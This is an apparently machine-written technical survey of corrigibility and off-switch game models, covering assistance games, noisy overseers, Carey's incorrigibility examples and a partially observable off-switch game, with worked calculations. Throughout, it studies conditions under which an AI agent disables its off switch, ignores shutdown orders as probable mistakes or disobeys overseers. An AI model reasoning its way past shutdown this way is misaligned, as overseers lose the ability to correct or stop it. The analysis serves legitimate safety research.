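# Corrigibility and off-switch models when the human overseer changes

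## The standard models and their fixed human

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown from the people in charge of it, without deceiving or manipulating them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion to AI research, and researchers have since built small mathematical models to find out when an AI agent would let a person, the overseer, switch it off. The papers usually call the overseer H and the agent R, for "robot".

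In nearly all of these models, the overseer's preferences and abilities are fixed, and nothing the agent does changes them. This is a simplification, because real overseers learn, get tired and change their minds, and a persuasive system may be the cause. This report examines what happens to the models when the overseer changes, but this section first describes them in their original form.

### Rewards, policies and expected utility

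The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a paper about human preferences that change, starts from this definition and stresses that the reward function is static.

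"On average" here means expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so carrying it is the better choice.

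The models below idealise the agent as choosing by a rule such as maximising expected utility. Neth (2025) analyses one of them in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, but first concedes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind current AI systems obviously corresponds to such a rule.

### What corrigibility asks for

Soares and colleagues begin with the default incentives of an agent that maximises a utility function. In most cases, that function will reach a higher value if the agent keeps running and keeps maximising it, so the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goals or turning it off. The agent still has this reason after learning that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the proposed change by its current goal. It may even gain by letting the programmers believe that the goals match.

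Against this default, Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four criteria:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

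Most formal work since has concentrated on the first criterion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates all four criteria but considers only the first. Thorstad also restates the philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that an agent heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage one. So there is already some disagreement about how much an agent may influence its overseer, and in which direction.

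When the overseer can change, the second criterion matters most, because an agent could obey every shutdown order it receives and still have prevented the important one from being given.

Soares and colleagues considered penalising deception but thought it unsatisfactory, because an agent that still gains from its programmers' false beliefs will search for ways to produce them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They wanted a design that never runs this search. They were also doubtful about the other obvious remedy, making the agent uncertain about its own goal, which the next two models develop.

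### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a human and an agent share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what that payoff is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition, and the game is also commonly called CIRL, after the paper's title. The definition extends a Markov decision process with a second player, a set of possible reward parameters, and a joint probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter. The reward parameter, theta, determines how the human evaluates outcomes.

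A single random draw sets the initial state of the world and theta. The human and the agent both know the distribution theta came from, but only the human sees theta itself. At each step, both players observe the state and act at the same time. Each then sees the other's action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and theta. The world then moves to a new state for the next step, but theta does not change; the definition describes the parameters as "static".

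The agent should learn the human's tastes without adopting them. In the paper's example, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Its objective, to maximise the human's reward, never changes, but its estimate of that reward improves over time.

A second example from the same paper shows how information passes between the players. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth theta and each staple 1 − theta, where theta is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. Suppose theta is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking every value equally likely. (The arithmetic from here on is added for illustration.) A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each,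 worth 1. But a robot that takes two paperclips to mean that theta is above one half will put theta at 0.75 on average and make ninety paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to this human, while fifty of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, provided the robot takes that to mean that theta is near one half.

So the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though no rule requires either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players do no worse if they ignore the rest of the history of play and base their choices only on the current state, the robot's current belief about theta and, in the human's case, theta itself. This result depends on theta being a fixed fact that the robot gradually learns.

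### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then shrank the assistance game to a single decision about shutdown. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the agent has one action in mind, worth some amount U to the overseer. The overseer knows U. The agent has only a probability distribution over it, so U does the job that theta did in the larger game. The agent moves first and has three choices:

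- It can act at once, bypassing the overseer, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 by convention.
- It can announce the action and wait. The overseer then either switches the agent off or lets it go ahead.

Choosing to wait and abiding by the answer is deference. The payoffs, which both players share, are these:

| Agent's move | Overseer would stop it | Overseer would allow it |
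|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

How much does the agent gain by waiting? Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the average over the agent's beliefs. The incentive to defer, written Δ (delta), is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

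Subtracting each alternative in turn puts the same quantity in a more telling form:

Δ = min{ E[−U · (1 − π(U))], E[U · π(U)] }

The left-hand term is the advantage of waiting over acting at once. It depends on the actions the overseer blocks and is positive when those are mostly harmful. The right-hand term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and it depends on the actions the overseer lets through. The formula takes the minimum of the two terms because waiting has to be better than both alternatives.

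Suppose the overseer is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. By Theorem 1 of the paper, Δ is then never negative, so waiting is never a mistake. If the agent also gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only optimal move. This follows because a rational overseer blocks only actions with negative U, so the left-hand term averages over losses avoided, and allows only actions with U of zero or more, so the right-hand term averages over gains kept. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if U could be either positive or negative.

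Later sections reuse the following numerical example, which was made for this reference. An action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The agent knows these odds but not which case it is in.

| Agent's move | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

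Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, since the overseer stops the bad action and allows the good one. Δ is 6 − 2 = 4, the expected loss that the overseer's veto prevents (0.4 × 10).

Waiting benefits the agent only if the overseer's veto depends on how good the action is. If a device that randomly allows the action 60 per cent of the time replaces the overseer, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 the agent expects from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a shutdown caused by lightning, which an agent has no reason to leave itself open to because it gives no information about U. They think this is also why earlier attempts, including the one by Soares and colleagues, did no more than make an agent indifferent to its off switch.

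Δ also depends on how uncertain the agent is about U. If the agent already knows U, a perfect overseer can only confirm what it would have done anyway, and Δ is zero. When the agent in the paper's model had a bell-shaped belief about U, Δ grew as the belief widened and shrank as its average moved away from zero in either direction. In the paper's simulations, the agent was most useful to its users when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, so designers shouldn't make agents as unsure as possible.

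Neth retells an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, that shows how small the incentive to ask can be. A software assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks every value to her between −40 and 60 is equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of 18, because Alice says yes with probability 0.6 and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The theorem still holds, and an assistant that is 90 per cent sure the booking is good for Alice still asks, but asking is better by only half a point, and even a small chance that Alice gives the wrong answer would eliminate that advantage.

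### Deference as information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to an older theorem about the value of information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with taxes. If a government picks the best tax regime for each state separately, its citizens' total income after tax will be at least as high as under any single regime, since it could always pick the same regime for every state. Similarly, a decision-maker who looks at the evidence first can choose the best act for each thing they might see. In the running example, an agent that chooses blind gets 2. If it first learns whether the action is good, it acts in the good case for 10 and stops in the bad case for 0, and the average is 6.

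Neth observes that the analogy is imperfect. An agent that learns something can still act as it likes, whereas an agent that defers gives up the option of carrying on after the overseer says no. That option is worthless if the overseer is perfect, because the agent would never want to use it, but it can be worth having if the overseer is fallible. A principle that Ahmed and Salow defend in place of Good's theorem seems to fit better. They hold that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, whether or not it ever learns the answer. Waiting for a perfect overseer makes the agent's action depend in this way on whether U is at least zero.

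One condition of Good's theorem matters for overseers who change. As Ahmed and Salow state it, making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. Looking at the sky to see if it will rain meets this condition, but asking a person can violate it. Neth notices that the assistant's proposal might itself change what Alice wants, and that the assistant might then have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy. Neth sets this aside as a complication, which is fair in a paper about something else, but the complication is a large one. If asking changes the overseer's answer, a "yes" no longer measures the quantity that the agent was unsure about.

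### What the agent must already be like

Another objection concerns the agent. The theorem applies to an agent whose goal is already the overseer's utility, whatever that turns out to be, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem. Before the off-switch game, Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry. They imagined a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure how to do it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist any attempt to stop it drugging people. The system is uncertain about how to maximise satisfaction, not about whether it should. It can learn almost nothing about the quantity it maximises from its programmers' protests, so by the logic of Δ it has little reason to wait for them.

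However, an agent may not automatically have an incentive to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together, since these could include respect for human preferences. In the off-switch game, for example, the agent loses nothing it cares about when a perfect overseer turns it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their game, in which the overseer's decision is the only source of information about U. An agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. In the running example, a perfectly reliable report on the action would be worth 6, the same as the overseer, so the agent would have no particular reason to prefer the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition of the result, along with well-calibrated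 uncertainty in the agent and a sufficiently rational human.

### What the proof holds fixed

In Theorem 1, the overseer's preferences are a single number, U, fixed before the game begins. U is the same when the agent forms its beliefs, when the overseer decides, and when the payoff arrives. The overseer's valuation is therefore the same before and after the proposal, so there is no need to choose which one counts.

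The overseer also knows everything relevant. They know what the agent is about to do and exactly what it will be worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, identify this as a general feature of earlier work on shutdown, which assumes that humans know everything the AI knows. Their competence is perfect too: from that knowledge the right decision always follows, and the agent is certain that it will. (The original paper does go on to relax this last point, with an overseer who sometimes errs.)

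The easiest assumption to miss is that the overseer's response doesn't depend on the agent's earlier acts. The function π takes only U as input, so it can't account for what the agent did yesterday, how it worded the proposal, or how many proposals the overseer has already approved that afternoon. The game has a single round, so there are no earlier acts to consider, and announcing the action only informs the overseer. "The Off-Switch Game" openly presents the game as a stand-in for richer situations, including communication, deception and coercion, and leaves play over many rounds to future work.

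These assumptions can fail separately, and the following sections relax them roughly one at a time. They begin with an overseer who approves some bad actions and stops some good ones, then turn to one who sees only part of the picture, where the agent partly controls which part. Next come assistance games in which the human is still learning theta or theta drifts, followed by an overseer whose skill depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent can change the person's preferences, the model has to treat theta as part of the changing state of the world, and once those preferences change, someone must decide which version of the person the agent should serve. The last assumption to be relaxed is that the overseer's order to stop reaches the agent as the overseer would have given it. After the models, the report covers designs for removing the agent's incentive to influence people and experiments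 in which AI systems learned to influence them.

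## An overseer who makes mistakes

Theorem 1 assumes that the overseer never makes mistakes. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to give the overseer a constant error rate, e, the probability that they approve a bad action or stop a good one. For now, the agent knows e and cannot change it.

### How much error deference survives

If the agent in the running example waits, a good action (+10) goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one (−10) with probability e. Waiting is therefore worth

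0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting at once is still worth 2. Waiting is worth 6 − 10e, where e is the probability that the overseer errs, so waiting is better when e is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 if the overseer errs a tenth of the time, but only 1 if the overseer errs half the time, in which case the agent does better to bypass them.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. More generally, suppose a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the agent's confidence p that the action is good is above one half. Waiting then beats acting exactly when the overseer's error rate e is less than 1 − p, which is how often the agent would be wrong if it simply acted. An agent that is 95 per cent sure therefore does better by waiting only if the overseer's error rate is below 5 per cent. For an agent that is 99 per cent sure, the limit is 1 per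 cent.

### Errors that depend on the stakes

A constant e treats large and small decisions alike, but people are more likely to slip when little depends on the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this with Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality. The overseer approves an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

β measures how noisy the overseer's decisions are. As β approaches zero, the overseer becomes perfect, and as β grows, the overseer's decisions approach coin tosses. (Some later papers multiply by β instead of dividing, so a higher β means a more rational person.) An overseer with a β of 5 wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time, an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time, and an action worth 20 less than 2 per cent of the time. In the running example, the threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a β of about 25.

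Suppose the agent's belief about U is bell-shaped, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to defer then has a compact form, which is Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess, and |μ| · Pr(C) is the loss the agent would expect if C happened at random, regardless of the action's value. For the agent to wait, the benefit, σ² · E[π′(U)], must outweigh this loss. π′ is the slope of the overseer's approval curve, so the benefit is large when the agent is very unsure and the overseer's approval rises steeply with the value of the action. An agent whose best guess is exactly zero will wait for even a very noisy overseer, because it expects to gain nothing by acting on that guess. If the agent already knows U, it will wait only for a perfect overseer.

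The paper's example of an agent that should not wait is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. Something might be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly tell what, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. Few people would disagree, but μ, σ and β are all the agent's own estimates, and by the same calculation it would bypass a competent adult if it rated that adult's judgement too low or its own too high.

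### Which mistakes matter

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both the bell-shaped belief and the Boltzmann overseer. It represents an error-prone overseer as a perfectly rational player whose goal is, with some probability, the overseer's true utility and otherwise its exact opposite. Since the overseer has only two options, pursuing the opposite goal amounts to making a mistake.

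The agent's best move then depends only on the probability that U is nonnegative, the average of U when it is nonnegative and when it is negative, and the probability that the overseer decides correctly in each case.

The overseer can now be better at catching bad actions than at allowing good ones, so the formula also shows which mistakes give the agent a reason to bypass the overseer. An action the overseer would approve goes ahead whether or not the agent asks, so asking matters only when the overseer would say no. The agent's only reason to bypass the overseer is therefore that they would stop some good actions.

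In the running example, waiting is worth 2 under a careless overseer who approves everything, the same as acting. The agent has no reason to disable the switch, even though the switch protects nobody. Under a very cautious overseer who stops every bad action but also 70 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 1.8, and the agent would rather bypass them. An incentive to defer is therefore a poor sign that oversight is working.

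Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that people do not try to minimise their own utility, and that the agent in this model never learns anyone's preferences. The first objection matters little here, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, but treating mistakes as minimising utility would not extend to an overseer with several options.

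The objection about learning is more serious. In one version of the off-switch model, the human reports preferences and the agent learns a utility function from the reports. If the human's rationality is limited, the agent provably remains under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that function. A standard neural network that outputs one best estimate does not represent this uncertainty.

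### Listening without obeying

How small an error can end deference? Neth works this out for the hotel example, in the version where the assistant is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the booking. A good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, so booking outright is worth 40. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

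This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. This threshold is much lower than the 10 per cent that equal stakes would give, because cancelling a good booking loses nine times as much as making a bad one.

Misleading answers at that rate are easy to imagine, since the assistant might mishear Alice, or she might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. Designers could try to build an assistant that ignores these possibilities, but Neth doubts that anyone would want to use it, because many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology. Neth gives the example of the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another.

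With the same numbers and ε at 2 per cent, the assistant gives up about 0.3 by obeying Alice. Asking her and obeying is worth about 39.7. Asking her and then deciding freely is worth 40, because the assistant is willing to hear her opinion but would book regardless of her answer.

Neth also questions whether an agent would always value the evidence. Good's theorem about free evidence assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may decline evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations. These arguments show that the guarantee fails, but not how often. The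 argument from misleading answers seems stronger because it includes a specific, small number.

One reply is that an assistant with good reason to doubt Alice's answer shouldn't defer to it. Neth accepts this if the assistant's prior (its beliefs before it hears from her) is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because the assistant would defer even if designers specified human preferences incorrectly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences correctly.

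### Orders and the preferences behind them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of the claim that a helpful agent should sometimes disobey. In the paper's model, a human gives a robot an order in every round, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights, theta.

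A blindly obedient robot follows each order as it comes. A second robot treats all orders so far as evidence about theta and takes the action that looks best given that evidence. If the second robot has the right model and uses the average of its updated beliefs about theta, it does at least as well in expectation as the obedient robot in every round. Obeying every order is the second robot's best policy only if the human is perfectly rational.

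An obedient robot carries out every mistaken order, while a robot that infers the human's preferences can weigh one odd order against many sensible ones. This advantage eventually grows larger if the human makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because each order is weaker evidence. In the long run, the inferring robot follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available. In a simulation by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned.

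This improves the human's payoff but makes the off switch less dependable. The proof also assumes that the robot correctly models how the human errs and what the human could care about.

### Getting the human's errors wrong

Misjudging how often a person errs can be harmless. Milli and colleagues consider a robot that uses no prior, only the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the theta that makes the observed orders most probable. If the human is Boltzmann-rational and the robot has the wrong β, its estimate of every weight is off by the same factor, so it ranks actions the same way and behaves the same. If the robot also uses a prior, a wrong β can change its behaviour, because β affects how heavily it weighs the orders against the prior.

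Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and overestimating their control over chance events, and had a program infer what they wanted. When the program misjudged the kind of error and treated these biases as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the people's behaviour and kept its prior.

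In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. A program that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more to them. In many cases the program did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength of that bias wrong.

With the right model, biased people often revealed more about their preferences than rational people did. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour supplied just 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour supplied 0.696 units.

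Boltzmann noise can help for a similar reason. An overseer with a β of 5 approves an action worth 1 about 55 per cent of the time and an action worth 20 about 98 per cent of the time, so repeated answers show roughly how much each action is worth. A perfect overseer approves both every time. Using this information requires a precise model of the overseer's errors, though, and Chan and colleagues analyse the possibility but give no practical method for obtaining such a model.

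*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) measured how a robot's performance in a cooking assistance game changes when its model of the human is wrong. A simulated human and a robot prepare ingredients together, and they succeed only if they complete the one recipe, out of four, that the human has in mind. Some humans teach by choosing ingredients that reveal the recipe, while others cook as if they were alone. Either type may choose perfectly or with Boltzmann noise. The table gives the success rate, as a percentage, for each pairing of the actual human with the human the robot had planned for.

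| Actual human | Robot expects perfect teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects perfect solo cook | Robot expects noisy solo cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Perfect solo cook | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy solo cook | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Mistaking a noisy teacher for a perfect one lowered the result by about one percentage point, compared with about thirteen for mistaking a noisy solo cook for a perfect teacher. Having a human who taught improved the result more than having an accurate model of the human did. This is a problem for designers, who can choose the model but not the human. In a pilot study with 12 real participants, a robot that expected teaching had a clear advantage only in the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes.

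Some apparent errors may not be errors. Developers commonly train language models on human choices between pairs of answers, and they usually require people to pick one. Someone who has to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will therefore look irrational to the agent, and they recommend dropping the assumption that people can rank every pair.

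An agent that overestimates the overseer's error rate in this way may stop deferring to someone who deserves it. In the running example, suppose e is really 0.05 but the agent believes it is 0.45. The agent acts at once, which is worth 2, when waiting would have been worth 5.5, a loss of 3.5. If it makes the opposite mistake, it waits, which is worth 1.5, when acting would have been worth 2, a loss of 0.5. The ratio of these losses depends on the numbers chosen, but it illustrates why an agent unsure of its overseer's competence might lean towards obedience.

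### Getting the preferences wrong

Milli and colleagues also gave their robot the wrong list of features. With irrelevant extra features, it was more obedient than it should have been but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes it would have done better to follow every order, because it couldn't make sense of orders that depended on something missing from its list.

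In an extreme case, no possible theta can explain an order. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The middle action is never the single best choice, whatever the weights, so a robot that acts on its estimate of theta will never carry it out. If the human keeps ordering it, the most likely explanation is that a feature is missing.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys at first, for ten orders in their simulation, and checks for each order whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the match is poor, the robot keeps obeying instead of relying on its model. The test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

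Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a system that guards against some modelling errors remains incorrigible with respect to the rest, and gives this test as an example. In Carey's own case, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it yields either 2 or −50. A safe action yields 1. One agent in ten has a sign error in its program and computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

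The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so orders do not affect its choice. The human loses 50 with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human's expected value is negative whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty agent ignores that order too.

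A sign error is unusual, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would do the same damage. In the running example, suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being good, the agent believes the probability is 0.99, and the overseer errs 5 per cent of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5. The agent reasons correctly from its beliefs, but the same false belief that makes the overseer necessary also leads the agent to bypass the overseer.

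Carey then tries an agent with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty agent will avoid the place where the rule applies if it can. It is sure that carrying on is best for the human, so it can only see a shutdown order as a mistake. It expects such mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but that is enough to make avoiding the place worthwhile.

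Rewarding the agent for shutting down makes sound agents shut down as well. Compensating it for the reward it would have received after reaching the button works only if the detour lowers its total reward. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and asks for designs whose safety depends on one small verified component rather than on an entire prior and reward function.

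### Fully updated deference

Even a well-built agent defers less as it learns. With equal stakes, it tolerates an overseer's error rate only up to its own chance of being wrong, and that chance shrinks towards zero as the overseer's answers reduce its uncertainty. Once the agent has learned everything it can from the overseer, it has no further reason to let them decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, called this the problem of fully updated deference.

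At that stage, protest has little effect. Take an agent that is 99 per cent sure an action is good and knows that its overseer errs 5 per cent of the time. If the overseer says stop, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84

The agent takes the order for a probable mistake and would still rather carry on.

Defenders of assistance games can answer that a good assistant should behave this way. If the agent has learned what people want, it is right more often than they are, and the results of Milli and colleagues show what people would lose by insisting on obedience. This holds if the agent's model is correct. But an agent with a wrong model can become just as certain, and it will explain away objections in the same way. To rely on the defenders' answer, people would have to know which kind of agent they had built, and an off switch is supposed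 to protect them when they don't know.

Another answer is to keep the agent uncertain by giving it a wide range of hypotheses about what people value and how they err. The finding that extra features make a robot more obedient supports this. Carey objects that reasoning over every hypothesis that could matter is intractable, so designers will have to take shortcuts, which may contain errors of their own.

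Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent that knew the human's preferences perfectly would have a reason to keep the off switch. The human may know some fact about the world that the agent doesn't, and may see that the agent's plan would be disastrous. The agent has this reason to defer for as long as the overseer has private information.

Defenders also observe, correctly, that any design can fail if its builders make a mistake. But designs differ in how much has to be right for the off switch to work. In an assistance game, the agent's beliefs about what people want must also be right, and the switch is there in large part because those beliefs might be wrong.

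### When asking has a price

The analysis so far has ignored the time and attention the overseer spends on each question. If these are worth c, waiting in the running example is worth 6 − 10e − c. When c is 1, the agent defers only while e is below 0.3. When c is 4, it has no reason to consult even a perfect overseer.

People judge small steps more reliably than long plans, so an agent could reduce errors by asking about each step separately. Suppose an overseer errs 30 per cent of the time when asked about a whole plan, but splitting the plan into ten questions lowers the overall error rate to 5 per cent. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the value, asking ten questions leaves 4.5 and asking one leaves 2.9. If each question subtracts 0.3, the values are 2.5 and 2.7, so the agent should ask about the whole plan even though the overseer is more likely to misjudge it.

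An assistant that asked permission before picking up each cup would be perfectly correctable but almost useless. Most people would prefer one that asks only when it is in real doubt, provided its doubts are well founded. However, such an assistant sometimes acts without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

Repeated play adds a reason to disobey a shutdown order. If the overseer rejects a proposal and orders a shutdown in the first of a hundred rounds, an agent that complies gives up ninety-nine rounds in which it might have found something the overseer wanted. An agent that can choose whether to comply may do better by staying on, doing nothing for a round, and then proposing something else.

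A third possible answer, "not this, but stay on", removes the difficulty if the overseer is rational, because they would then order a shutdown only when nothing worthwhile was left to do. The difficulty remains if the overseer is fallible. A mistaken shutdown would forfeit ninety-nine rounds, so the agent has more reason than in the one-round game to treat the order as a slip. It might still drop the rejected proposal and idle, which is a much milder failure than that of Carey's faulty agent, which carries on with the harmful action. But the agent would have to take the overseer's "no" as good evidence about the proposal, and the agent in the Bayes calculation doesn't, since it is still 84 per cent sure after hearing "stop".

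## An overseer whose information the agent can shape

An overseer who is perfectly rational and has stable preferences can still stop a good action, because they may lack a fact that the agent has. The previous section gave the overseer's private information as a reason for the agent to keep deferring. But agents have private information too, and one that has read every file and log may have far more than the person in charge. A rational overseer's decision then depends partly on what the agent tells them, what it hides, and what they can infer from the fact that it asked.

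### The partially observable off-switch game

Garber and colleagues build this into a partially observable version of the off-switch game. The state of the world is random, and the human and the agent each receive an observation that may reveal only part of it. The moves are the same as in the original game, and the shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Asking does not itself reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules and the odds. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, meaning the two players' rules of behaviour that together give the highest expected payoff.

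Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and the agent writes code to do it. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code suits either the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"). All four combinations are equally likely. Only the human knows the version, and only the agent knows which kind of code it has written. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

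| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the human allows it. Each version comes up half the time, so the expected payoff is 1.

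The players do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and waits for the human only when the code is modern. The human still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The four cases yield +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4, which is the best the pair can achieve. Only the outcome for legacy code on version 1.0 has changed. If asked, the human would rationally have blocked that code and missed a gain of 3.

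By Theorem 1 of the original game, an agent never loses by waiting for a rational overseer. Here waiting does lower the payoff, even though the overseer makes no mistakes and shares the agent's goal. Bypassing the human compensates for the agent's inability to report the kind of code. If it could report this, it could always wait, the human would allow only the two good combinations, and the payoff would be 8/4 = 2.

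### When one side knows everything the other does

The original theorem holds in a more general form. Garber and colleagues call the agent's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the human's own observations reveal. In that case, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always waits. The human doesn't have to know the whole state, or even exactly what the agent saw.

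Conversely, if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits. An agent that had learned a person's preferences and could see everything the person sees would be in this position, which is the problem of fully updated deference again.

### Better information can reduce deference

Between these extremes, one might expect an agent to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant of the file game. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

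| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the agent to always wait. The human allows the code on 2.0 and stops it on the two older versions, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human can see the full version number, they stop the code only on 1.0. The best plan is then for the agent to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

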